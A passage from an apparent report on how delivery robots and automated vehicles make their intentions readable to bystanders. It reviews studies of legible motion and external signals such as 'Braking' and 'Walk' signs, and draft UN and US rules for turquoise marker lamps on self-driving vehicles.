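Timing has limits similar to those on exaggeration. Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, tested a delivery robot that Woven by Toyota developed for apartment buildings in Japan. In a pilot with ten people, the robot drove down the middle of a corridor and moved to one side when it came within a set distance of the person. Moving aside at 2 or 4 metres was abrupt and made people feel less safe. Participants found 6 metres uncomfortably close, while some found 10 metres confusing, perhaps because they did not realise the robot was responding to them. The team chose 8 metres.

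The robot has to start early partly because it can move sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Shifting by half a metre therefore takes at least 2.5 seconds. In that time, a robot driving at 0.4 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.2 come 4 metres closer together.

In the main study, 42 employees of the company developing the robot walked past it in a mock hallway. They rated the early move as safer and smoother than keeping a constant speed, slowing down or stopping near the person, but it did not help them walk faster. Working for the company may have made them rate the robot more favorably in general, but that would not easily explain why they preferred one movement to another.

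The advantage disappeared at a blind corner, where no movement did clearly better than the rest. Many participants said they had barely noticed a difference. If a robot and a person first see each other when they are 3 metres apart, the robot's motion cannot give the person notice at 8 metres. Shiba and colleagues conclude that motion alone may not be enough at corners and suggest adding light or sound.

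### Motion among many objects

Most laboratory tests of legible motion use two or three well-separated objects. *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) compared a tidy row of five objects with a crowded table of 20. Forty people watched a Baxter robot's arm reach for an object and pause partway, then ranked their five best guesses about its target.

The robot used two planners. One was based on the method of Bodden and colleagues, which did well in Wallkötter and colleagues' comparison of ten scoring methods. This planner keeps the hand high until it is over the target, then lowers it quickly. The new planner treats the target as attracting the hand and the other objects as repelling it, so the hand steers away from things it is not going to pick up. The repulsion depends partly on how cluttered the table is, which the researchers calculate from how far the objects'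 arrangement departs from an even spread.

Clutter made people's guesses worse with both planners. The new planner did better on the crowded table, especially early in the reach, but the two did about equally well on the tidy table, so a test with only a few objects would not have shown the difference.

Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues say they have "conclusively shown" that results from tidy scenes do not carry over to cluttered ones, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from two tables. The crowded table had four times as many objects and a messier layout, so the study cannot separate the effect of having more options from that of having them close together. Some of the decline was inevitable, because a random guess is right one time in five on the tidy table and one time in 20 on the crowded one. Still, a pavement with doorways, parked bicycles and several people on it has both problems,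 and the planner that works best in a tidy laboratory may not work best there.

They also recommend that researchers distinguish between people who have trained with a robot and people who have not. A trained colleague can learn any movement the robot repeats consistently. Consistency does little for someone meeting the robot for the first time, so a planner that works well in a factory may fail with passers-by even if the scene is equally cluttered.

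### Several observers, one path

A robot on a street usually has more than one person near it, and they do not all see the same part of its route. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, state the problem formally. Each observer o has a visibility region V_o and sees only the part of the path that lies inside it. For observers whom the robot wants to inform, the aim is to find the path that maximises

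Σ_o M_o · Legibility(part of the path inside V_o)

The sum is over all observers, and M_o is the weight the designer gives each one. The legibility score is Dragan and Srinivasa's, calculated separately for each observer from what that observer can see.

An example with a single observer shows how much visibility matters. The path that would be clearest to someone who could see everything curved away from the wrong goals and never entered the region the observer could see, so it scored 0.333, about the same as a blind guess among three goals. A straight path crossed that region and scored 0.440. A planner that accounted for visibility scored 0.452, only slightly better, because staying in view meant heading more towards the wrong goals. The scores were calculated rather than judged by people, and the planner knew exactly what the observer could see. On a street, it would have to estimate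 this for people who turn their heads and walk about.

When a planner adds up several observers' scores, the path with the highest total can still be unclear to one of them. Suppose that one path scores 0.9 for a driver and 0.4 for a pedestrian, while another scores 0.6 for both. With equal weights, the planner chooses the first, because its total is 1.3 instead of 1.2. A planner that maximised the lowest score would choose the second and make the robot much less clear to the driver. If the robot has only these two paths, somebody has to decide whose understanding matters more, because better optimisation cannot settle that.

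Experiments with people point to the same conflict. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, showed 300 people videos of a robot waiter from five seats around a restaurant table. Participants moved a slider to show how sure they were that it was coming to their table. The researchers had planned one path for each seat, plus a standard legible path that assumed everybody could see the whole room.

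People in the seat with the worst view could see 25% of the standard path and about 44% of the path planned for that seat. Personalised paths helped people with restricted views identify the robot's goal, but did not help those who could already see the whole route. When the robot was going to the other table, paths planned for one seat were often less clear from the other seats. Results could also differ between two seats equally far from the targeted one, because one had a better view of where the robot came from. A path planned for one person may therefore not work for someone nearby.

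The personalised paths had a drawback even for the people they were meant for. When the robot was coming to their own table, people in the two seats with the poorest views more often became unsure again about where it was going. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a sharp turn made the robot look as if it would go past. Participants often said they judged by the direction the robot was moving, which the researchers' model of the observer left out.

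A path shaped to be clear to one bystander may be unclear to others, which weakens the case for relying on many bystanders for oversight. The robot should be clearest to the person it is about to meet if the aim is to avoid a collision, but if the aim is to have a mistake caught, it should be clearest to whoever is best placed to stop it, who may be behind it.

### Who pays for clarity

Readable motion mostly benefits the people around a robot, while the operator loses time because the robot takes longer routes and does more of the avoiding. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) weighs clarity against efficiency for a robot arm that helps people with motor impairments reach for objects, but there any delay falls on the same person the motion informs. When a robot delivers a parcel along a pavement, the customer waits longer so that passers-by get a clearer signal. For example,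 a delivery robot that was 10% slower all day would complete 18 trips in the time it now takes to complete 20. The loss would be smaller if the robot exaggerated its movements only when someone was near.

The operator or manufacturer decides how much efficiency to give up for readable motion, in effect by setting one number in the planner. Passers-by have no say in this setting and cannot see it. Operators have some reason to give up efficiency, because a robot stuck in a standoff with a pedestrian earns nothing, and the company may lose its permission to use the pavement if people complain. But these incentives favour motion that helps people get past the robot. Making a wrong destination obvious to strangers takes just as much time, and it benefits the operator only if one of those strangers can stop the robot before it does damage.

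## Lights, text, arrows and sounds

A robot can use a lamp or a display to signal its next move without taking a longer route. It can also signal the move before its motion changes. For example, a car's software may decide to stop for a pedestrian well before the car begins to brake, and a light can show that decision at once. Engineers call such devices on automated vehicles external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs).

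De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, describe a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues that tested whether displays on cars help pedestrians judge when to cross. Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. Cars that were going to stop began braking 35 metres away, and their displays changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe sooner with any of the four displays than with none, and the effect was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car began braking. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because human drivers have few ways of showing that they are about to slow down. When the car was not going to stop, the displays made people less inclined to cross.

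### Four kinds of message

Signals can tell people about four different things.

| Content | Example | What a bystander can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A lamp showing that automation is on | Whether to look for a driver's reaction |
| Intent | "Braking", or an arrow on the ground | What the machine is about to do |
| Perception | "I see you" | Whether the sensors have registered her |
| Instruction | "Walk" | What she is supposed to do |

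Motion conveys intent well but status poorly. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) cites a study in which a car crept forward. Some pedestrians took this for bad human driving and others for advanced automation.

Perception signals could fill a gap in oversight by showing bystanders what a robot has detected. The woman with the dog could not tell whether the delivery robot's camera had detected the approaching car. De Winter and Dodou describe an experiment by Epke and colleagues in which a simulated car displayed the text "I SEE YOU" in response to a pedestrian's hand gesture. People stopped gesturing sooner because they knew the car had detected them. But the same message on the delivery robot would show the dog walker only that it had detected her, not the approaching car. To help her catch the fault, the robot would have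 to signal that it had detected the car, and she would have to know that a missing signal indicated a problem.

People often cannot tell whether a signal describes the vehicle's plan or tells them what to do. De Winter and Dodou list studies in which the word "GO", an arrow or a red lamp confused participants in this way. Some people mistook light strips for sensors.

### Arrows and flashing lights on a robot

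A simple signal of intent can show either the robot's next movement or its destination. Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos (2021), in *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?*, tested both kinds of signal on two devices, a projector that cast a green arrow onto the floor and a pair of orange lamps that flashed like a car's indicators. They filmed a robot about as tall as a person as it drove round an obstacle to a junction, paused for five seconds, and then either turned or went straight on. In an online study, 229 people watched the robot without any signal and then with each kind of signal on each device.

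People rated the robot's social acceptability on a five-point scale. When it turned, the arrows scored 0.9 points higher than no signal and the lamps 0.7 points higher. When it went straight on, the arrows scored one point higher than no signal, but the lamps scored only slightly higher. Like a car's indicators, the lamps stayed off when there was no turn to signal, so a stranger could not tell a robot that was going straight on from one that had no way to signal. The arrows worked best when they showed the next movement, and the lamps when they showed the next destination.

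This is better evidence about what people like than about what they understand. Three of the six statements in the acceptability score concerned the robot's "communication", so a robot without signals was unlikely to score well. Participants rated how clearly the robot showed its next movement, but did not have to predict it. Hetherington and colleagues also note that sunlight can wash out a projected arrow and objects can block it.

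### Why "Walk" is riskier than "Braking"

A "Braking" sign is correct as long as the vehicle is braking, but "Walk" is good advice only if nothing else is about to hit the pedestrian. As an invented example, suppose that another car is coming in the next lane in 10 of every 100 encounters, and that the stopped car's sensors miss one of those ten. The stopped car has driven perfectly, but its "Walk" sign is wrong once in every 100 encounters. Someone else, such as a person on the other side of the road, may also see the sign and follow it.

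De Winter and Dodou report that human-factors experts and existing international guidance advise against instructions for these reasons, but they also give the case in favour. People understand "Walk" immediately but have to learn what a pattern of lights means, and pedestrian traffic lights give instructions too. However, a traffic light also stops the cars in the other lanes, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

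An instruction such as "Walk" also replaces the bystander's own decision about whether it is safe to go. In the five steps of oversight, she skips from reading the signal to acting on it. Someone who reads "Braking" still has to make that decision, which gives her a reason to check the next lane.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of sign on a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars. Forty-five people aged 20 to 28, most of them postgraduates, each crossed the street 18 times while wearing a headset that tracked their eyes. The cars in one lane always yielded, and those in the other did not. The cars in each lane had no sign, a sign describing the car ("Braking" or "Driving"), or a sign addressing the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). Every sign matched what its own car was doing.

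Without signs on the cars, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before stepping out. When only the cars in the near lane had signs, the average fell to 8.9 seconds if the signs described what the car was doing and 7.6 seconds if they gave an instruction. But when the cars in both lanes had signs, people waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, longer than with no signs. Signs on the far cars also drew people's eyes away from the nearer ones. The far lane's share of the time people spent looking at cars before crossing was 17% with no signs, 34% when only the far cars had signs describing what they were doing, and 27% when only the far cars had instructions.

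Ye and colleagues also counted how many people were misled about the other lane by a yielding car's sign. They counted a person as misled if both their time looking at the non-yielding cars and their waiting time fell below cut-offs. They derived these cut-offs from trials in which the yielding cars had no sign.

| Lane that yielded | Cars with signs | Misled by "Braking"/"Driving" signs | Misled by "Walk"/"Stop" signs |
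|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near lane only | 16% | 42% |
| Near | Both lanes | 29% | 4% |
| Far | Far lane only | 11% | 53% |
| Far | Both lanes | 7% | 47% |

Instructions misled far more people in three of the four situations, and the exception is hard to explain. A "Stop" sign on the far cars may have warned people who had already crossed the near lane, but 31% of people were still misled when the near cars showed "Braking" and the far cars showed "Stop".

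In this study, being misled means checking too little, not being hit, but people did cross with less time to spare. With no signs, a near-lane car reached the crossing point an average of 2.6 seconds after the pedestrian had left it. With signs in one lane, the average was between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds, and with signs in both it was between 1.2 and 1.9. Participants who trusted the signs more had more close calls in the near lane, while those who said they understood such signs had fewer. Participants still rated "Walk" and "Stop" as more useful and more satisfying than the signs that described the car, so a company that chose signs by customer survey might well pick the riskier ones.

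### Feeling safer and crossing sooner

*eHMI for All* (2026), by Colley, Kopp and colleagues, tested a signal on a single yielding vehicle, a virtual automated car with a pulsing blue-green light band around all four sides. Forty people met the car as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, with and without the band. In some trials, other people stood nearby or somebody cut across the participant's path.

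People felt safer with the light band (1.62 compared with 0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3). They also trusted the vehicle more (3.72 compared with 2.97 out of 5) and found it easier to understand (3.93 compared with 3.11 out of 5). These benefits did not depend reliably on the person's role or on the distractions.

Their behaviour changed much less. Pedestrians did not step out reliably sooner, and they divided their attention among nearby vehicles and people much as before. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists about 1.4 seconds later. The signal's timing may be part of the reason. Some participants complained that it came late, and Colley and colleagues acknowledge that a light that comes on only when a car has stopped merely confirms what its braking has already shown. They recommend signalling three to five seconds before the vehicle arrives.

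Every car with a light band yielded, so people who trusted such a car were always right, and the experiment cannot show whether the band helped them trust the car only when they should. It also does not show how someone who had not been told about the light would interpret it. Colley and colleagues write that they left the signal unexplained to test whether it was intuitive, but before each trial with the band, participants read that it would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross.

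That explanation probably mattered, because in a 2021 experiment, *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, people found a vehicle's intent easier to understand with an external interface, and explaining the interface helped them read it correctly. Passers-by rarely get an explanation, and may have to learn several designs. According to De Winter and Dodou, one survey had found 70 interface concepts by mid-2019.

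In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 153 people online how they would cross in front of a fully automated car. Participants answered first for a car with no display and then for one with text, a walking figure, a speedometer, a label and a loudspeaker. The number who would wait for the car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 63 to 46, while the number who would cross immediately rose from one to 13. About 80% said the display would make them feel safer, but 15% said it would make them feel less safe.

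Marcus and colleagues accurately describe the earlier crossings as more confident, but stepping out immediately in front of an approaching car is not obviously an improvement. The study also relied on written scenarios, and everyone read a description of the display just before answering the second time, so some of the change may reflect what people thought the display was supposed to do.

### Whether vehicles need signals at all

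The usual argument for external interfaces is that drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first by eye contact and gestures, so a driverless car leaves a "social interaction void" that a display must fill. De Winter and Dodou give three arguments against external interfaces and five in favour, and leave the question open. One argument against them is that this void may hardly exist. Drivers rarely gesture to pedestrians, who often cannot see a driver's eyes because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windscreen.

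Researchers have tested this on real streets by hiding a car's driver. For *Ghost driver* (2015), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues put the driver in a car-seat costume and added sensors and decals to the car. The disguise convinced more than 80% of participants that the car was driving itself. The team used the same method in a later *Ghost Driver* paper (2016) to study 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle.

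*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore and colleagues, 2019) also used a hidden driver. According to De Winter and Dodou, pedestrians usually crossed without noticing the car's unusual features and hardly changed how they walked, even when the driver's seat looked empty. De Winter and Dodou also cite a study by Cefkin and colleagues in busy traffic, in which pedestrians often did not see the car's light strip, although most of those interviewed liked the idea of one.

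Some pedestrians do react to the missing driver. In the ghost-driver study *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), the car had human-like displays, and some pedestrians still gestured to it, apparently to show that they wanted to cross or to thank it. Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* describes a two-day Swiss trial near a supermarket in which older pedestrians tried to make eye contact with whoever was in charge. A status signal could at least save such people from having to look for someone in charge.

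Workers who share a floor with robots also pay most attention to motion. *But Where Are You Going?!* (Fraune and Knepper) combines five small studies from Amazon warehouses. In one of them, 16 workers walked around with a cart-moving robot and said aloud what they noticed. The study was about the robot's lights, so the workers talked about those most. Apart from the lights, they commented on motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature.

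But the same workers also wanted simple signals, such as blinkers, for moments when the robot's intent was ambiguous, and many wanted to know when it had noticed a person. In another study, workers played the part of robots meeting people head-on. They waved or mimed a blinker to show which side they would pass on, and none of them exaggerated their path as a legible-motion planner would. Fraune and Knepper conclude only that it did not occur to the workers to ask for legible motion, not that it is useless.

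One worker's comment shows why motion alone may not be enough. When a robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, the worker concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. The stop was evidence that the brakes worked, but not that the robot could detect people. A passer-by without a worker's training would have even less basis for judging what the robot could do.

### When motion is ambiguous

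Supporters of external interfaces can accept that people rely mostly on motion and still argue that signals are for when motion is unclear. De Winter and Dodou describe an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues that varied when a driver made eye contact and whether the car yielded. Eye contact made no difference when the car was far away, and people did not want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if the driver was looking at them. But eye contact made people much more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting.

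The delivery robot's intent is just as unclear when it slows down approaching the kerb, and a truthful signal of that intent should help most at such moments.

Accident records also suggest that people can misread a vehicle's motion. De Winter and Dodou cite a European analysis of 56 crashes between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists at intersections. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. Some of these people might have acted differently if the vehicle had shown whether it had detected them. Reliable detection and braking would help more, because the pedestrian or cyclist would not have to notice anything.

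The ghost-driver studies do not rule out this more limited use of signals. Suppose motion is clear in 98 of 100 encounters and ambiguous in two (these figures are also invented). A researcher watching a crosswalk for an afternoon would correctly conclude that people seldom need a signal, and might see hardly any of the cases in which one could prevent an injury. But if people ignore a signal in the 98 clear encounters, they may also miss it in the other two. Designers therefore need to make it easy to spot without drawing people's eyes away from the rest of the traffic, as the far-lane signs did in the study by Ye and colleagues. Cyclists have even less attention to spare. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* found that they look at a vehicle only intermittently, and recommends signals they can read in a single glance.

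### People who cannot see or hear a signal

Most of these signals are useless to blind pedestrians. Colley and colleagues tested only participants with normal or corrected vision, and none of the experiments with truthful signals described above reports separate results for blind or deaf participants.

Surveys of the general public can easily overlook these groups. Participants in the study by Marcus and colleagues ranked the loudspeaker as the least necessary part of the display. In their written comments, however, they repeatedly called sound important, especially for people with visual impairments. An average ranking doesn't show that the lowest-ranked part may be the only one some people can use.

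A beep can alert a blind person to a nearby robot, but it doesn't indicate whether the robot is stopping or which way it will turn. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other signals. Speech can convey what a vehicle is about to do, but listeners need to know the language and may not be able to tell which of several vehicles is speaking. A spoken "Walk" is also riskier for a blind pedestrian than a written one is for a sighted pedestrian, who can check for cars coming in the next lane.

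Some of the Amazon workers wanted robots to beep at blind corners or when people came too close, since a busy person might not be looking. A deaf worker would not hear the beep, and at a blind corner could not see the robot's lights or motion either. Workers also suggested a beacon light at the end of an aisle to show that a robot was inside, which would help a deaf person but not a blind one. A robot could give the same message in light and sound, but somebody who is both deaf and blind would still miss it. At a blind corner, the robot therefore also has to slow down enough to stop for a person who hasn't noticed it.

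## Standards for signals on automated vehicles and robots

A passer-by cannot learn a separate set of signals for every manufacturer, so a signal helps strangers most when all manufacturers use it the same way. Road users already rely on standard brake lights and indicators to tell when a vehicle is slowing and which way it is about to turn, and automated vehicles have both. Regulators are now working on a lamp that shows whether a person or a machine is driving.

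### The turquoise marker lamp

An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving while it is engaged. SAE International, an engineering body, puts such systems at Levels 3 to 5 on its scale of driving automation. At Levels 0 to 2, the car only supports a human driver, who has to supervise it constantly. An ADS marker lamp is a turquoise lamp that shines while an ADS is driving.

SAE International first published its guidelines for this lamp, J3134 *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp*, in 2019 and revised them in December 2025. The ten-page document covers the lamp's use, performance, installation, activation and switching. It is a recommended practice, so it is binding only if a regulator adopts it, but the drafters of both the UN and US rules have drawn on it.

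The lamp shows only that the car is driving itself. If an automated car failed to yield in one of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the lamp would be lit in all 1,000, so it could not help a pedestrian pick out the dangerous one. It is more useful to a police officer who sees somebody asleep behind the wheel and must decide whether to stop the car.

### The draft UN regulation

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that many countries apply to new vehicles. Its working party on lighting saw the first draft specifications for marker lamps in October 2024, in *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp (ADS ML)* (2024) by GTB, an international group of vehicle lighting experts. GTB has written much of the text since then.

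The June 2026 specifications, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), set the following brightness ranges in candelas. An ordinary candle gives off about one candela.

| Lamp | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 50–300 | 10–125 |
| Rear | 20–120 | 4–42 |

The ranges for side lamps depend on the type of lamp. Separate ranges apply at night because a lamp bright enough to see in sunlight could dazzle people after dark. All the lamps are turquoise and sit at least 25 centimetres above the ground. The June draft makes front and rear lamps mandatory, while the rule for side lamps depends on the vehicle's length.

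The lamps come on automatically, and only in fully automated mode. The draft prohibits manual switching, which is probably its most important rule for bystanders. If drivers could turn the lamps on themselves, they could mislead the police in order to look at a phone.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps*, the task force's chair also proposed requiring the lamps to switch off when the system stops driving, work independently of all other lights, and stay off in any country that does not allow them. A car that drove itself into such a country would therefore have to turn its lamps off even though the system was still driving.

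### Whom the lamp is for

In October 2025 the working party's chair and experts from France, Japan and the European suppliers' association CLEPA supported making the lamps visible from all directions. They wanted the police and all road users, including pedestrians, to be able to see them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp*.

A Japanese proposal from September 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists the purposes of the lamps as social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and smooth passage for emergency vehicles. It does not list helping pedestrians to catch a mistake. Enforcement is a form of oversight, but trained officers carry it out, and social acceptance is closer to reassurance.

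The same proposal rules out flashing and would switch the marker lamp off on the side where an indicator is in use, giving the signal of intent priority over the signal of status. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR*, whether the lamp may pulse was still undecided in April, and there was a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Pulsing could change what the lamp means. Colley and colleagues used a pulsing blue-green light band to show that a car would let people cross, whereas a steady lamp of the same colour would show only that the car was driving itself. A pedestrian who confused the two might step out in front of a car that was not going to stop.

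Vehicle makers have objected to making lamps compulsory at all. An industry position paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* argues that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads. It also warns that the lamps could attract violence against the vehicles, help cargo thieves choose targets, put children at risk and give attackers another way to interfere with a vehicle. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in avoiding a mandate, but some of these concerns are plausible, since a lamp that lets police identify a driverless lorry would also let thieves identify it.

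### The text after the October and November meetings

By September, the draft was less strict. It set requirements for lamps "if fitted" and tentatively stated that countries could still prohibit them, according to the task-force papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The task force planned to finish a version on 22 September for the working party's session on 20–23 October.

That session did not settle the text, so the regulation was still a draft going into the task force's 26 November meeting, with some fairly basic engineering questions open. In mid-November, GTB submitted a list of further points for discussion, which is posted with the meeting papers on GlobalAutoRegs. The points include how the lamps should change between their day and night levels, what rules should apply to strips of light, and how far the brightness requirements should take account of the new US proposal. Another is whether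 a marker lamp could replace a daytime running lamp. A marker lamp may give at most 300 candelas, while a daytime running lamp must give at least 400.

Heavy trailers can hide the lamps on the lorry pulling them, so GTB also proposed folding reflective markers for the trailers. The markers would need no electricity and would therefore work on any trailer. They would suit companies that use automated lorries between depots and human drivers for the rest of the journey. But somebody would have to fold the marker each time a human takes over. If they forgot, it would show the wrong status, which the ban on manual switching was meant to prevent.

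### What the Chinese survey can show

For the same meeting, China submitted a survey of 4,865 people in 26 provinces. Of the respondents, 83.6% supported marker lamps on automated vehicles, but only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the vehicle. Respondents preferred dedicated lamps to other ways of identifying automated vehicles. On seeing an automated vehicle, 72.3% of pedestrians hesitated, 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down, and 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away.

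This survey is large enough to show quite precisely what people want. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 83.6% would be about one percentage point. But a large sample does not make people better at describing their own behaviour. When Moore and colleagues tested a car with a hidden driver on a real street, pedestrians hardly reacted to it.

The 72.3% figure also has no baseline. Pedestrians hesitate in front of ordinary cars too, and the figure concerns automated vehicles, not the effect of a lamp. To measure the lamp's effect, researchers would need to drive the same vehicle past pedestrians with the lamp on and off, in random order, and record how the pedestrians behaved.

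Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to say whether hesitation is good. A pedestrian may catch a mistake if she uses the extra second to check whether the car is slowing down, but she makes coordination worse if she just stands there while the car waits for her. Drivers who change lanes to avoid an automated car may create a new risk. In all these cases, people would be reacting to the kind of vehicle rather than to what this particular one is doing, so their trust would not be calibrated to how well it is working.

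Respondents also prioritized the lamp's visibility from behind. This would help drivers following the vehicle but do little for a pedestrian about to cross in front of it.

In September, the task force discussed results from a government-funded Korean project that tested signals showing intent. Pedestrians decided whether to cross 3.64 seconds faster with projected messages, and all of them decided to cross when the message was that the vehicle was yielding. Trust in automated vehicles rose from 24.0% to 41.5%. These results are good for coordination if the message is always true, but a crossing rate of 100% is alarming if the message is sometimes false, because no one looked at the car and decided to wait.

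### Lookalike lamps

A marker lamp for automated vehicles is useful only if other vehicles do not have one. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Smith describes a Chinese shopping mall where new cars had turquoise lights beside the headlights, along the bumper or on the mirrors. The cars came from more than one manufacturer, and all of them had only Level 2 driver support.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, worries that turquoise lights will become useless as a sign of automated driving if cars show them when no ADS is engaged. An officer who sees a person playing a video game in a car with turquoise lights needs to know whether that person should be watching the road, and Smith says "maybe no but also maybe yes" is not a sufficient answer. He does not argue that these lights are already misleading the public, because he thinks it unlikely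 that most people associate turquoise with automated driving yet. Mercedes already uses the colour to show that its Level 3 system is driving, and at least one Chinese developer has similar lamps on its robotaxis.

A small number of lookalikes would cause this problem, because automated vehicles are still a small minority on most roads. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 passing cars are driving themselves and that all 20 have their turquoise lamps on. If no other car has turquoise lights, anyone who sees them can be certain that an ADS is driving. If 2% of the other 980 cars have decorative turquoise lights, that adds about 20 more, and the probability that a car with turquoise lights is driving itself falls to roughly 50%.

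Wrongly believing that a car is driving itself is probably more dangerous than wrongly believing that a person is driving it. An officer who makes the first mistake may let a driver who should be watching the road go on playing a game. A pedestrian who makes it may stop trying to catch the eye of a driver who could have responded. The opposite mistake would probably matter less to her, provided that she still watched how the car moved.

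Smith mentions Chinese warnings against exaggerating what driver support can do, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which prohibits marketing likely to confuse people about a vehicle's automation. It is less clear whether a coloured lamp counts as marketing. Smith asks regulators to watch for turquoise on new, imported and retrofitted vehicles, and the Chinese survey likewise calls for enforcement against unauthorised lamps. A manual switch on a genuine lamp would create the same confusion as a lookalike. Regulators can ban such switches in a technical standard, but they have to find retrofitted lamps on the road.

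### The US proposal

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 108 governs vehicle lights, and requires brake lights and signals of intent such as indicators. According to Smith, it prohibits an additional lamp on a new or imported vehicle if the lamp "impairs the effectiveness" of the required lighting. This rule may do little to protect a turquoise marker lamp, because the standard does not require one.

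The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a change to FMVSS No. 108 on 23 October 2026 (Federal Register document 2026-21794). PRIA's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* gives the proposal's title as "Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles". EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026) reports that the proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 26 October, with comments due by 25 November.

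The proposal calls the colour cyan, but the lamp is essentially the one in J3134. It differs from the UN draft mainly in the details.

| | Draft UN regulation | US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Front and rear, with side lamps depending on vehicle length | One or two lamps at the front, at the rear and on each side |
| Minimum height | 25 cm | 15 inches (38 cm) |
| When the lamps are on | While the ADS is driving | While the ADS is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road |
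| Legal effect | Applies if a manufacturer fits the lamps, and countries may ban them | Applies if a manufacturer fits the lamps |

A lamp 30 centimetres above the ground would therefore meet the UN draft's height rule but break the American one. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, adds that the US lamps would have to shine steadily and all switch on and off together. They would go off as soon as the system expected a human to watch the road again. This would show that responsibility had passed to a person, but it would not signal a fault. If the software failed to detect a pedestrian and did not register the error, the lamps would stay on.

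The proposal would also stop manufacturers from adding more cyan lights along the body, which should help against some lookalikes. It does less about automated cars without lamps. *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026) describes it as an "if equipped" standard, meaning that companies must follow the specifications only if they choose to install the lamps. If half of the 20 automated cars in the earlier example have no lamps, a bystander who assumes that every car without a turquoise lamp has a human driver will be right about 99% of the time, because nearly all such cars do, but she will still be wrong about half of the automated cars.

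NHTSA has not put a figure on the safety benefit and, as EconoTimes reports, does not think it has enough information to require the lamps. The industry's position paper reaches the same conclusion. An optional rule costs almost nothing and prevents each company from choosing its own colour. But it makes the safety benefit harder to measure, because the companies that choose to fit lamps may differ from the rest in other ways that affect safety.

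The proposed blue-green lamps are meant mostly for other drivers. In *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, Garner-Bunch (2026) presents them as a way for other motorists to identify automated lorries. A pedestrian could also see the lamps, but they would not show whether the lorry had detected her.

### A light for a stopped lorry

A separate US request concerns something closer to a fault signal. When a lorry breaks down, its driver normally has to place warning triangles or flares on the road, which a driverless lorry cannot do. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has asked for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to PRIA's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?*. The exemption would also cover other companies with Level 4 lorries if they notified the federal trucking regulator first.

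Aurora had already used the beacons under existing waivers on 34 lorries, which travelled more than 500,000 miles between October 2025 and January 2026. The beacons were active for less than ten hours in total, and Aurora reported no crashes while they were on. With no crashes in ten hours, the usual 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 0.3 per hour, or one crash every three hours and twenty minutes. The true rate is surely far lower, but these figures are little help in estimating it.

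The beacon warns drivers coming up behind a stopped lorry that there is an obstacle ahead, but it does not show what went wrong. It is still a sensible signal, because the software only has to detect that the lorry is standing where it should not be, without identifying the error that led to it. A vehicle whose software is steering it towards the wrong place with high confidence has no comparable way to detect the problem, so nothing triggers a warning light.

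### Robots off the road

The marker lamp would not help the woman with the dog at the kerb, because the UN draft covers cars, buses, lorries, some light four-wheeled vehicles and trailers, but not a knee-high delivery robot on a pavement. Several robot standards are more relevant to her, but they do not provide a signal that she could learn once and recognise on every robot.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to treating bystanders as people with their own needs. It grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A delivery robot that keeps a detailed record of its sensor data could therefore get a high grade for investigators and a 0 for bystanders, a difference that a single overall grade would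 hide.

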